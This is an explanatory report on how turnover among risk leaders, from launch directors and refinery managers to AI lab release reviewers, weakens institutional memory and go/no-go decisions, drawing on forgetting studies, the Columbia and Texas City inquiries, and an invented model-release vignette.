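# How turnover among risk leaders affects institutional memory and go/no-go decisions

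## What is a risk-owning role, and what does its holder know?

A risk-owning role is any post whose holder approves, blocks or formally advises on a risky activity. For example, a launch director lets a countdown run or stops it, and a panel at an AI company advises on whether a new model is safe enough to release. A go/no-go call is a decision to proceed or stop at a defined point, such as a launch, a restart or a model release.

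If people leave these posts often, the organization may lose knowledge about its own risks, and its decisions may start to depend on who holds the post at the time. Most of the evidence on how much this happens comes from factories, accident inquiries, banks and regulators. Very little comes from AI labs, so most claims about the labs are inferences from other fields.

### Deciding and advising

US rules for commercial launches split the role in two. The federal regulation *§ 450.103 System safety program* (eCFR) requires a launch operator to name a mission director, who gives the final approval to proceed, and a safety official, who has direct access to the mission director. The safety official may examine every part of the operator's ground and flight safety work and must report problems. The mission director must ensure that all of the safety official's concerns "are addressed". This seems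 not to give the safety official a veto, since the mission director could address a concern by explaining why the launch should go ahead anyway.

The launch director of NASA's Artemis moon program announces the final "go", according to the host of NASA's podcast episode *Artemis II*. According to NASA's profile *Charlie Blackwell-Thompson*, the same person has held that post since January 2016, through the program's two launches, Artemis I in November 2022 and the crewed Artemis II on April 1, 2026. If a new director had taken over between those launches, they would have led the crewed countdown without having directed an Artemis launch before.

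A regulator makes its own decision from outside the organization. Under eCFR's *§ 450.45 Safety review and approval*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a safety approval if it determines that the applicant can launch without jeopardizing public health and safety. The Associate Administrator for Commercial Space Transportation heads this part of the agency.

A bank's chief risk officer can often refuse a loan or trade that would breach a limit, but usually only advises the board on how much risk the bank should carry overall.

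AI labs have adopted the same split. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks from its models, an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), recommends the safeguards that a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, included a commitment to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The commitment does not cover how long each officer stays in the position.

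Turnover affects deciding and advising roles differently because their holders take different things with them when they leave. A new decider has the full power of the post immediately but knows little about which risks earlier holders accepted. A new adviser has the right to speak, but their influence depends partly on reputation. A safety official who was right about a faulty valve two years ago will be taken more seriously than one who arrived last month, regardless of formal rank.

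### Five kinds of churn

Churn is frequent change in who holds a role. The simplest kind is departure, when the holder leaves the organization and colleagues can no longer ask them questions. Many employers try to limit the loss with an exit interview, but Galan (2023), reviewing the empirical research in *Knowledge loss induced by organizational member turnover*, reports a concern that departing employees may not want to share what they know.

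In a rotation, the holder moves to another post in the same organization, often on a fixed schedule. Colleagues can still consult them, so less knowledge is lost than if they had left. But rotation interrupts feedback. A reviewer who approved something in the spring has moved on when the consequences appear in the autumn, and their successor did not make the decision. Some of the studies that Galan reviewed recommend rotation as a way to spread knowledge between people, so it may well build memory across an organization while reducing it in any one post.

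While a risk-owning role is vacant, decisions either wait or go to someone whose main job is something else. A vacancy also leaves no overlap between one holder and the next. If the old reviewer leaves in June and the new one starts in October, they cannot have a face-to-face handover, which is the planned transfer of duties, open issues and know-how.

Organizations often cover the gap with an acting appointment. The acting holder can have full formal authority. The FAA, for example, defines "Associate Administrator" to include anyone the Associate Administrator designates to exercise the authority of the post. But long-term thinking suffers, because someone who expects to be gone in three months has good reason to put off a fight over a limit that looks wrong, and colleagues who dislike the acting holder's views have good reason to wait for a replacement. This is an argument from incentives,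 not a measured result.

Reorganization is the easiest kind to miss, because duties, teams or reporting lines can change while the staff list stays the same. A test engineer who used to bring odd results to the reviewer now works in another division and brings them to someone else, or to nobody. Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, cite a case study in which Karsten found that changes in a company's organizational form coincided with changes in its memory. One case cannot establish that reorganization caused the changes in memory, but it is easy to see how it could.

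### Where an organization keeps its past

Institutional memory is the past experience an organization can still use, wherever it is stored. Archivists tend to use the phrase more narrowly. In the Society of American Archivists' *institutional memory* entry, it means employees' recollections, especially the stories that explain why the organization made a decision, and it generally excludes written records.

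Management researchers mostly start from a 1991 paper by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, who treated organizational memory as stored information from the past that an organization can use in present decisions. They identified six places where it is stored. *A Literature Review on Organizational Memory from 1991 to 2021* (Florescu and Ispas, 2022) describes what each one contains. The examples from risk work below are invented.

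- Individuals hold memories, beliefs and values. A reviewer remembers which supplier's sensors drift in cold weather.
- Culture consists of shared language, symbols and stories, like the one about a near miss that every new hire hears in the first week.
- Routines, which Walsh and Ungson called "transformations", are procedures, rules and systems. A checklist has a step 14 because somebody once skipped it.
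- Structures are the roles themselves. An organization that employs a safety official has learned something, even if no one now there remembers what.
- Workplaces ("ecology") are the physical setting. The reviewer sits next to the test team and overhears things.
- Outside archives include former employees, partners, consultancies and even competitors.

When someone leaves, their knowledge moves from the top of this list to the bottom. Florescu and Ispas doubt that outside sources are worth much. They argue that such sources count as memory only if the organization can reach them when it needs them, and that recalling what a fired employee knew is "almost impossible". They apply the same condition to current staff, whose knowledge doesn't help the organization if they are unwilling to share it.

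In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson noted that Walsh and Ungson's list left out internal databases and paper records, which they assumed was an oversight. The omission matters a good deal for turnover, because files are the main thing a successor is sure to get. Ackerman and Halverson also pointed out that Walsh and Ungson's 1991 paper cited no empirical studies.

Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 respondents at multi-unit firms in German-speaking Europe. Firms with more standardized procedures had better organizational memory, but codification, which means writing knowledge down and storing it where others can find it, fully accounted for the relationship. This suggests that standard procedures help memory to the extent that they get people to record things. However, the survey compared ways of organizing work and did not track what happened when someone new took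 over a post.

Over 18 months, Ackerman and Halverson studied a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits at a Silicon Valley company. In the opening exchanges of a single call about missing eye-care coverage, the agent used three software systems, the telephone system and scrap paper. Almost all of the mental work went into knowing which source to turn to next rather than processing the information. Florescu and Ispas describe a related idea, transactive memory, in which the members of a group keep directories of who knows what and how to reach it.

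This was a routine personnel question, and the answer was in a database. A risk reviewer's questions are rarer and the sources more scattered, so knowing where to find answers probably matters more in that role. A successor who has every document but lacks that knowledge is likely worse off than the size of the file suggests.

### What the holder cannot write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not written down and may be unable to write down. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His example was riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation and still ride well.

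Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole (staying upright, the patient's illness) and relies on many small particulars without attending to them. Turning attention to the particulars makes the performance worse, so asking experts to list what they are doing can interfere with their work, and the list will be incomplete in any case. Polanyi accepted that studying a worker's movements can identify some of the separate acts that make up a skill, and that this helps in training. The learner must still discover the knack of putting them together.

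Polanyi's medical example is the closest to risk work. Textbooks teach students the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi called this knowledge useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside, which he thought took practice under a teacher's guidance. He was not writing about launch directors or model evaluators, so applying his point to them is an inference, but a fairly safe one where the job consists of looking at many test results and sensing that something in them is off.

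In this report, tacit knowledge has a broader meaning than Polanyi gave it. It includes what a person could have written down in five minutes but never did, as well as what nobody could write down. An organization can collect the first kind with a form, but people need to spend time together to pass on the second.

### The written limit and the judgment that applies it

A threshold is a stated level of risk or capability at which an organization must decide differently or add stronger safeguards. A threshold judgment is a decision about whether the evidence puts a given case above or below that level. Because the threshold is written down, it remains when staff leave, but someone has to make the judgment again for each case.

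The wording of a risk threshold can leave its meaning open. The February 24 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set one threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, "into a single year". Readers were unsure whether this meant that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast, or only that researchers had become twice as productive, which is a much lower bar if other things hold research back. Anthropic rewrote the passage on April 2 to specify the faster improvement in capabilities. Anyone who took over the job in March with only the text to go on could have picked the wrong meaning in good faith.

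Clear wording would still have left some questions open. Earlier that February, under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research ability, but added that confidently ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the next version, two weeks later, the company admitted that it could not yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold.

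The evidence can also be inaccurate. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its past evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's best performance. One such technique is to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. Without these techniques, a test can underestimate what the model can do. Anthropic thought the risk of a large error was low, and it had disclosed the limitations in an internal report, so there was a written record of them.

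### An invented release review

In an invented case, an AI lab tests every new model on tasks that a novice computer attacker would need help with. If the model completes 60 percent or more, the lab must add stronger safeguards before release. Ruth, who has reviewed these results for three years, leaves on a Friday. The following Monday, a new model scores 57 percent, and her successor, Daniel, has to make the go/no-go decision.

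Ruth knew that the test gives scores that are too low, because the automatic grader rejects some correct answers that take an unusual route. When she and a colleague regraded an earlier model by hand, its score rose by five points. She also knew how the committee had set the threshold of 60. In a trial with human novices, a model's help began to make a real difference at a score of about 65, with answers graded by hand. The committee subtracted five points to cover variation between runs. Nobody had discovered the grading fault then, so the margin does not cover it. Ruth also remembered an objection she had settled over the phone before the last release, when a network security specialist said the tasks were too short to show what the model could do in a long session.

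| Daniel's question | What he sees in the file | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How did the model score? | 57 percent, in a signed test report | The grader took about five points too many off an earlier model |
| Where is the limit, and why? | 60 percent, in the written policy | The hand-graded trial result of 65, and the purpose of the five-point margin |
| Did anyone object last time? | "No open objections", in the minutes | The specialist's name and her complaint about short tasks |

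Daniel compares 57 with 60 and approves the release. Nothing in the file would make a careful person hesitate. Ruth would have added five points to get 62, and held the release until someone had regraded the answers or the lab had added the safeguards.

Knowing only part of the history might not have helped Daniel. If a colleague had told him about the faulty grader and the limit's five-point margin, he could easily have concluded that the margin was there to absorb the grader's error. He would then have approved the release with more confidence, without knowing that he had used up the allowance for run-to-run variation.

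Very little of the knowledge Daniel lacks is tacit in Polanyi's sense. Ruth could have put the grading fault, the origin of the limit and the specialist's name on one page. That page would have been a decision record, a written account of a decision with its reasons, the doubts raised and the conditions for reopening it. She probably could not have written down how she came to suspect the grader. She had read a lot of transcripts, and these looked too good for their score. Daniel may learn to see that after reading a few hundred transcripts himself, and sooner with Ruth beside him.

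Ruth could also be wrong. Her five points rest on one regrade of one older model, and the new model may write its answers in a way the grader handles well. Regrading Monday's results by hand would show whether she is right, and Daniel would order that the same afternoon if he had any reason to. If Ruth had moved to another team instead of leaving the company, he could have called her, but the file gives him no reason to do that either.

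## How fast do organizations forget when people leave?

Daniel lost most of what Ruth knew over one weekend. The loss is harder to see in real organizations because nobody can measure their knowledge directly. Researchers estimate it from the time or labor an organization needs to do the same kind of job again. Their estimates vary widely. In one study, pizza franchises kept less than half of their know-how from one month to the next, while in another, an aircraft maker kept about 96 percent.

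### The retention model

Most of these studies treat know-how as a stock that grows with work and shrinks with time:

E(t) = λ × E(t − 1) + q(t)

E(t) is the experience the organization can use in period t, and q(t) is the new experience it gains in that period. The retention rate, λ, is the share of accumulated experience still usable after one period. If λ is 1, the organization keeps all its experience, and a plane it built ten years ago helps it as much as one it built last month. If λ is below 1, recent work counts for more.

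Researchers count experience in units of output, such as planes or ambulance runs. They assume that jobs get quicker as experience grows, then look for the retention rate, λ, that best fits the recorded job times. They therefore infer retention from performance rather than directly measuring what people remember.

Suppose an organization starts with 100 units of experience and adds 10 a month. At the aircraft rate of 0.96, it has 106 units after one month and about 112 after two, and it levels off at 250, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. At the pizza rate of 0.474, it drops to 57 and then 37, and levels off at 19. For the same amount of new work, the first organization ends up with 25 months' worth of experience and the second with less than two.

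The pizza figure comes from a 1995 paper by Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple, as reported by Sune and Fernandez (2009) in *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*. Benkard estimated the aircraft figure from Lockheed's L-1011 airliner in *Learning and Forgetting*. David and Brachet (2011) estimated the figure for Mississippi ambulance companies in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*. They also cite Peter Thompson's estimate for the yards that built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War. The last two columns below assume that no new work comes in.

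| Setting | Published retention rate | Left after a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza franchises | 47.4% a month | About 0.01% | 4 weeks |
| Ambulance companies | 70% a quarter | About 24% | 6 months |
| Liberty shipyards | 35% a year | 35% | 8 months |
| L-1011 production | 96% a month | 61% | 17 months |

David and Brachet report that the pizza franchises retain 5 percent of their knowledge after a year. A retention rate of 47.4 percent gives that result when compounded over four periods instead of twelve, so they seem to have read a monthly rate as a quarterly one.

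Lockheed built 250 L-1011s between 1970 and 1984. In Benkard's data, the labor needed per plane had fallen by plane 112 to about a sixth of what the first one took. It then rose again, even though Lockheed's cumulative output kept growing. Annual output had swung between 4 and 42 planes, and Lockheed had laid off workers in the lean years and often couldn't rehire them. A model in which experience only accumulates cannot reproduce the rise in labor. When Benkard let experience decay, the model's squared error fell from 12.9 to 2.9.

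The estimate of 0.96 comes from a version that also let experience carry over only partly between two types of L-1011. Doubling the stock of experience cut labor per plane by 35 to 40 percent. At those rates, the next plane would take roughly 35 to 45 percent more labor after a year without production.

None of the rates in the table measures turnover alone. Benkard's rate includes the effects of people leaving the company, changing jobs within it, and getting rusty, and of routines lapsing from disuse. Job changes may have mattered a lot at Lockheed, where the union contract let senior workers move up into vacancies and, during layoffs, push junior workers out of their jobs. In the industry, one opening could set off changes in as many as ten positions, which might leave nine people still at the company but new to their jobs.

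### How much of the loss comes from departures

In a 1990 paper, Argote, Sara Beckman and Epple examined whether turnover affected productivity in the Liberty shipyards. According to Sune and Fernandez, they found that production knowledge faded quickly but that turnover had no effect. They presumed that the way the yards were structured had protected the yards from turnover.

Another possible explanation is that researchers in studies of that kind had data only on whole firms, so they could test only whether adding hiring and separation rates to the model made a difference. David and Brachet point out that these rates don't show how much experience a firm loses. If one ambulance company replaces a veteran and another replaces a beginner, both record the same turnover, but the first loses much more experience.

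David and Brachet could estimate separate retention rates for the experience of people who stayed and people who left, because their records named the paramedic on every run. They used about 613,000 trauma runs from 1991 to 2005 to build each paramedic's history, and measured performance in the last five years of that period as the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at the hospital. Dispatchers sent whichever crew was near and available, so experienced paramedics could not pick the easy cases.

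Each quarter, the company kept about 77 percent of the past experience of people who stayed and about 37 percent of that of people who left. Over a year, this compounds to 35 percent for stayers and 2 percent for leavers. The quarterly rate for leavers is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 22 to 51 percent, but even the top of that range is well below the rate for stayers. David and Brachet attribute about 62 percent of all forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skills among those who remained.

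Adding hiring and separation rates to the model did not change these results. David and Brachet conclude that earlier studies relying on such rates may have understated the effect of turnover, and the shipyard study could be one of them. But ambulance work differs from shipbuilding, and the shipyards may really have been better protected against turnover.

An organization can lose most of its past experience in a year and still perform nearly as well, if a newcomer can do most of the job from training. For example, a paramedic with 50 percent more experience finished a run about 40 seconds sooner, on runs that averaged 36 minutes.

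Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, studied 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected the gains from those projects. Quality is more relevant to risk work than minutes saved are, since a reviewer's job is to keep faults out, but the study covers forgetting in general, not forgetting caused by departures.

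### Strict procedures and clear roles

Ton and Huckman, in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, used 48 months of turnover data from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was concentrated in stores where managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures. Where managers enforced the procedures, rising turnover did no measurable harm.

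The strict managers may simply have been better managers, since nobody assigned them to stores at random. An experiment by Rao and Argote (2006), which Sune and Fernandez describe, avoids this problem because the experimenters set both the amount of structure and the turnover. Groups that lost members did better if they had specified roles and existing routines, but the amount of structure made no difference in groups that kept their members. Apparently, people who have worked together for a while can manage without written roles until somebody leaves.

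Strict procedures may protect an organization from the effects of turnover only up to a point. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), a study of 30 divisions of one public agency, found that performance on highly standardized tasks rose with turnover at first and fell once turnover was high. Simulations that build on James March's 1991 model of organizational learning, such as *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also found a benefit from a low level of turnover.

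Sune and Fernandez studied the burden on the people involved by interviewing lecturers in a university management department about 33 changes of staff on 25 courses. In their first semester, new lecturers spent about four times the usual preparation time, and they needed at least three semesters to become expert in the subject. The burden was smaller where the course had standard materials and rules.

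A change of course coordinator caused more trouble than a change of lecturer. Courses that got a new coordinator changed more and took much longer to settle. The coordinators decided the content, divided up the work and handled problems, and Sune and Fernandez call them the main keepers of the course's knowledge. The study is small, covers one department and relies on what people remembered, but unlike most of the output studies, it separates the person who runs the work from the people who carry it out.

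### Carley's simulation

Kathleen Carley used a computer simulation in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (1992) to ask whether an organization's structure changes what turnover does to it. Vyhmeister (2005), in *No Right Way*, describes how this family of models works. The organization faces one problem after another, all similar but never quite the same, and must give a yes-or-no answer to each, such as go or no-go. With nine analysts, a round runs like this:

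1. A problem arrives as a string of facts, each either present or absent. Each analyst sees only a few of them.
2. The analysts check their own memories for the same pattern and give whichever answer was right most often before. An analyst with an empty memory goes with the majority of the facts in view.
3. In a team that votes, the majority of the nine answers becomes the decision. In a hierarchy, three managers each receive answers from three analysts, compare them with their own memories and pass one answer up to a leader, who decides in the same way.
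4. Everyone learns what the right answer was and adds it to memory.

Carley added turnover to this cycle. People leave and take their memories with them, and newcomers take their places. The organization's score is the share of decisions it gets right.

Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, partly because a hierarchy loses information at each level. Suppose nine analysts are split evenly among three managers, and five say yes, three under one manager and one under each of the others. A majority vote of all nine would be yes. But if each manager reports the majority view of their own analysts, the leader hears one yes and two nos.

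When turnover was high, hierarchies suffered less than teams that vote. Sune and Fernandez explain that managers limited the damage any single analyst could do. A manager remembers the results of many past combinations of analysts' answers and weighs a newcomer's bad answer against them before it reaches the leader, whereas a voting team counts that answer directly. The advantage was clearest for problems that do not split neatly into parts, where each person can get their own part right and the combined answer can still be wrong.

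If this explanation is right, a hierarchy protects mainly against turnover at the bottom. When a manager leaves, the organization also loses the memory it used to correct analysts' mistakes. Risk-owning roles are usually near the top, so Carley's result is not good evidence that a company with a clear chain of command can change its chief risk officer every year without harm.

People in a laboratory behaved somewhat like the simulated analysts. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, gave two creative problem-solving tasks to 109 groups of four. In some groups everyone could talk to everyone, and in others all messages went through one central member. Turnover hurt the fully connected groups, whose members had developed a shared sense of who knew what that newcomers lacked. The centralized groups did better with turnover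 than without it. Their newcomers could tell at once whom to talk to, and the groups used the newcomers' ideas.

Argote and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Kyle Lewis and colleagues, in which groups that replaced one member did worse than both groups that kept everyone and groups that replaced everyone. The remaining members tended to ignore what the newcomer offered and expected them to fill the old member's place. A new safety adviser joining an established release committee could be treated the same way, though the participants in these experiments were not senior officials with careers and reputations at stake.

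### Federal IT projects

Some of the evidence closest to risk-owning roles comes from government computing. Hong studied information technology (IT) projects at 94 US federal agencies between fiscal years 2015 and 2021 in *When does employee turnover matter?* (*Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, 2025). Turnover among IT staff was associated with project delays. The delays were smaller at agencies that gave central authority to their chief information officer or had standardized their tasks.

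Both features helped most when employees left by choice and when those leaving were managers. Hong attributes this to the structures retaining knowledge about the work, so less of it leaves with the employee. The result for managers matters here because most of the other studies concern paramedics, shop workers or students. It also suggests that structure can cushion some losses above the lowest level, which we would not expect from Carley's mechanism alone.

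However, Hong measured delay, and a project can finish on time with a serious security flaw. Agencies with strong information officers may also be better run in ways unrelated to memory. The study does not show what happens when the chief information officer, who holds the central authority, leaves.

### From routine work to rare judgments

No study described so far measured a launch decision, a loan limit or a model release. Applying their findings to such decisions is an inference, and their retention rates should not be used as estimates there. Some differences between the settings studied and these decisions make turnover among risk leaders look worse than the averages suggest, and others make it look less important.

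A departure takes away a larger share of a role's experience when only one person holds the role. Suppose that in one quarter an ambulance company loses paramedics who hold 5 percent of its experience. At David and Brachet's rates, it still keeps about 75 percent of its past experience that quarter, compared with 77 percent if nobody had left. When the only holder of a post leaves, the same rates imply that the organization keeps 37 percent of what that person had built up. An AI lab with a thousand employees could lose its only head of preparedness and record turnover of just 0.1 percent. David and Brachet warn against generalizing to work that people produce jointly, as most release decisions are, so the 37 percent is only an illustration. Whatever the exact rate, an average across many employees understates the loss in a post with one holder.

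Experience with rare decisions also fades between occasions, even if nobody leaves. NASA's two Artemis launches were almost three and a half years apart. At the L-1011 rate, only about a fifth of the experience from the first would have remained by the second, even though the launch director was the same. This calculation leaves out the experience gained from rehearsals and simulated countdowns, and nobody has estimated a retention rate for launch teams. But where real decisions are this rare, keeping the same person in the post is not enough to keep their judgment fresh.

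However, judgment may fade more slowly than routine skill. David and Brachet cite research which found that people forget fixed sequences of steps especially quickly, and much of the work in the output studies consists of such sequences. A reviewer who has learned to distrust a certain grader may remember that for years. If so, more of the forgetting in a risk office would come from departures and less from rusty skills.

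An expert's departure matters less, however, when new technology is about to make their knowledge obsolete. Benkard estimated that even two types of the same airliner shared only about 70 percent of their production tasks. AI labs replace their models far more often than Lockheed replaced its planes, so some of what an experienced reviewer knows about the last model will not apply to the next one. If the lab changed models but kept the same grader, Ruth's knowledge of the grader would still apply, though her sense of how the old model wrote its answers might not.

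The findings on strict procedures are the easiest to apply too broadly. Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks. A store's procedures cover most of what its staff do in a day, but a release policy covers less. Daniel followed the written procedure exactly when he compared 57 with 60, and the fault was in the procedure. The store results probably apply to the routine parts of risk work, such as running every required test and recording every objection. There is much less reason to expect them to apply to threshold judgments, which the written rule does not settle.

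The largest difference is in feedback. In the models Vyhmeister describes, analysts usually learn the right answer promptly and without error after every decision. A paramedic knows within the hour how long a run took. A risk leader who stops a launch never finds out whether it would have failed, and one who approves a launch with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster will see it succeed 99 times out of 100. A new risk leader therefore cannot rebuild a predecessor's knowledge just by doing the job for a few months, as a new paramedic mostly can. An organization could forget a safety lesson without any change in its output.

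## What have inquiries into disasters found about turnover?

The inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 both describe heavy turnover, but neither names it as a cause. They give more weight to budget cuts, schedule pressure and how managers responded to warnings. In both cases, some of the people who knew about the danger were still in their jobs.

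### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia disintegrated during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing all seven crew members (Jones, Frank and colleagues, *Self evaluation tool*). About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had broken off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) that NASA had accepted damaged seals in much the same way before it lost Challenger in 1986.

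After Challenger, NASA moved management of the shuttle program from Johnson Space Center in Houston to its headquarters in Washington, to prevent the communication failures that had contributed to the accident. In 1996 it moved management back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who headed the program at headquarters, told NASA's Administrator, Daniel Goldin, that this would restore the flawed structure from before Challenger. Goldin gave O'Connor several chances to make the case, but disagreed and went ahead, and O'Connor resigned. NASA's leaders therefore still knew why the agency had made the original change when they reversed it, and O'Connor's departure was a result of that decision.

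Goldin ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, longer than any other Administrator, so the agency undid this reform under unusually stable leadership at the top. Lower down, the shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,100 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002, and the number of headquarters civil servants working on the shuttle fell from 120 to 12. NASA froze hiring for most of the decade. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, these cuts and the transfer of work to contractors removed layers of experience that had once allowed NASA to check safety for itself. This was mostly downsizing rather than churn. NASA cut many posts entirely, and better handovers would not have helped much where there was no successor.

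One part of the damage assessment did pass to different engineers just before the accident. Boeing estimated the damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles with a computer model called Crater. A team in Huntington Beach, California, had always run or overseen this work, but Boeing finished moving it to Houston in January 2003. Columbia's last flight was the first without the California team's direct involvement. The Houston engineer who ran the model had formal training but had used it only twice before. The engineer doubted that Crater suited such a large piece of foam but did not consult the California team.

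Engineers had tested Crater on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and they estimated this piece at 1,200 cubic inches. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of a tile. The assessment team discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris, though nobody knew whether it would do the same for a piece 400 times larger.

An experienced user might have challenged that reasoning, so the handover may have made the assessment worse, but it probably did not decide the outcome. The California team had no tests of large debris either, and the foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which is made of a different material and needed a separate calculation. The engineers also wanted photographs of the wing, whatever Crater predicted. Managers had already decided that the foam was no threat to the flight, and they stopped a request for images.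 If an AI lab gives an evaluation to a new team shortly before a release, that team could similarly use tests outside their proper range, though this is an inference from one engineering case.

Managers also remembered an earlier foam loss. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, wrote in an email during the flight that NASA's rationale for flying after a foam loss three months earlier "was lousy then and still is". Her team still treated the foam strike as a maintenance problem.

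The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned, in its advice on reorganization, that institutional memory is lost "as personnel and records are moved and replaced". But it gave more weight to organizational culture, which it said can persist after key people leave. NASA had appointed new directors at its three human spaceflight centers after Challenger, but the old habits returned. The Board concluded that retirements, resignations and transfers alone would not solve the agency's problems.

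A mistaken belief may survive turnover more easily than the doubts about it. New arrivals at NASA could learn from the official classification that foam was a routine problem. They would have had to read the original analysis themselves, or find someone who remembered it, to learn how weak it had been. The Board did not test this explanation, but it fits the way the belief lasted.

People can also learn from an accident that happened before they arrived. Starting in 1996, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, Naval Reactors, taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident. According to the Board, NASA had not used any of its past accidents to train new engineers.

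### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit when they overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which ignited. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180.

*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007) cites a separate panel, led by James Baker, that counted nine plant managers at the refinery since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. BP had merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, at the end of 1998. In 2001 it combined the refinery with four chemical plants, and it later broke up the combined site. Both times, it moved the process safety department, which works to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, to a different part of the organization.

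A few months before the explosion, the refinery's managers had commissioned a survey of its safety culture. Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. The consultants told the managers that they had never seen so many leadership changes in such a short period, and that safety initiatives were as short-lived as the leaders' tenures. They also reported a view that it was more acceptable to avoid spending on the condition of the equipment, because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

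This supports the argument that people who expect to leave soon have less reason to deal with slow problems. A manager could know exactly which pipes were corroding and still leave them for a successor, so the argument does not depend on lost knowledge. However, the evidence is what people at one site told consultants, and the survey did not compare how much short-serving and long-serving managers spent.

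BP's incident records were also incomplete. The unit's vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three of these appeared in no BP database, and BP had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three quarters of startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records that showed it. A new plant manager who asked for the unit's accident history would have received a short, reassuring file, much like Daniel's.

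In 1992 federal inspectors cited a similar vent system at the refinery as unsafe and recommended connecting it to a flare, which burns off escaping gas. The next year Amoco dropped a plan to remove all such systems because of the $400 million cost. In 1997 it replaced the old drum and stack on this unit with similar equipment, again without a flare. Rapid turnover from 1997 onward cannot explain the 1993 decision. BP passed up further chances to remove such systems in 2002, when managers were changing fastest, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that budget pressure had affected the decision about this unit several times.

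By early 2005, the people in charge knew that the refinery was dangerous. In November 2004 they had shown supervisors a presentation with photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion contained a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's refining leadership had asked for a 25 percent cut in the 2005 budget, and the head of the refinery had won back less than half of it.

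The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed among the root causes the failure of BP's senior executives to make sure that someone evaluated the safety effects of major changes in organization, personnel and policy. Here the Board criticizes BP for not reviewing the changes, without saying whether the changes themselves did harm. Elsewhere it says that poorly managed mergers, leadership changes and budget cuts greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe, but it does not separate their effects.

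The Board recommended that the federal workplace safety regulator require a formal safety review of organizational changes, including changes in staff experience. In a 2002 survey it cited, only 44 percent of chemical processing companies covered organizational change in their procedures for managing change.

### A control room full of newcomers

At Texas City and NASA, newcomers usually had experienced colleagues nearby. *Retaining Knowledge for Process Safety Management* (Kelleher, Potts and Pomares, 2017) quotes David DeLong's account of a case where they did not. After an ethylene reactor exploded at a petrochemical plant on the Texas Gulf Coast, investigators found that the unit's engineer and the control room operators had all been in their jobs for less than a year, following retirements and other departures.

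DeLong finds it unsurprising that the explosion was blamed on operator error, given how inexperienced the staff were. This account comes closer to blaming turnover than either of the larger inquiries does, but it is second-hand and gives no plant name, date or description of the error. It is therefore hard to judge whether an experienced operator would have avoided the error.

The case does show why the timing of departures matters. Suppose a unit has five key people, each with a 20 percent chance of being in their first year. If they come and go independently, the chance that all five are new at the same time is about 1 in 3,000. The chance is far higher when a generation retires together or a company hires many people at once after a freeze. An average turnover rate would not reveal this, because it is the same for a unit that replaces one person a year and a unit that replaces all five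 every fifth year.

In *Why Are the New People Making the Same Mistakes That the Old-Timers*, process safety consultant Dowell (2018) describes a plant where almost every operator suffered an injury or needed first aid from contact with an organic acid during their first six months. Experienced operators doing the same tasks did not. The written procedures were adequate, but new operators didn't believe the acid was as dangerous as people told them, so they took shortcuts. The plant began training them on an out-of-service unit that contained only air and water, and early injuries declined. Dowell later heard that injuries went up again after the plant stopped the training.

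Dowell gives no injury counts, and the final rise is hearsay. Still, the example suggests that much of the danger came from how the plant prepared new operators, and that the plant could reduce the danger without keeping operators longer.

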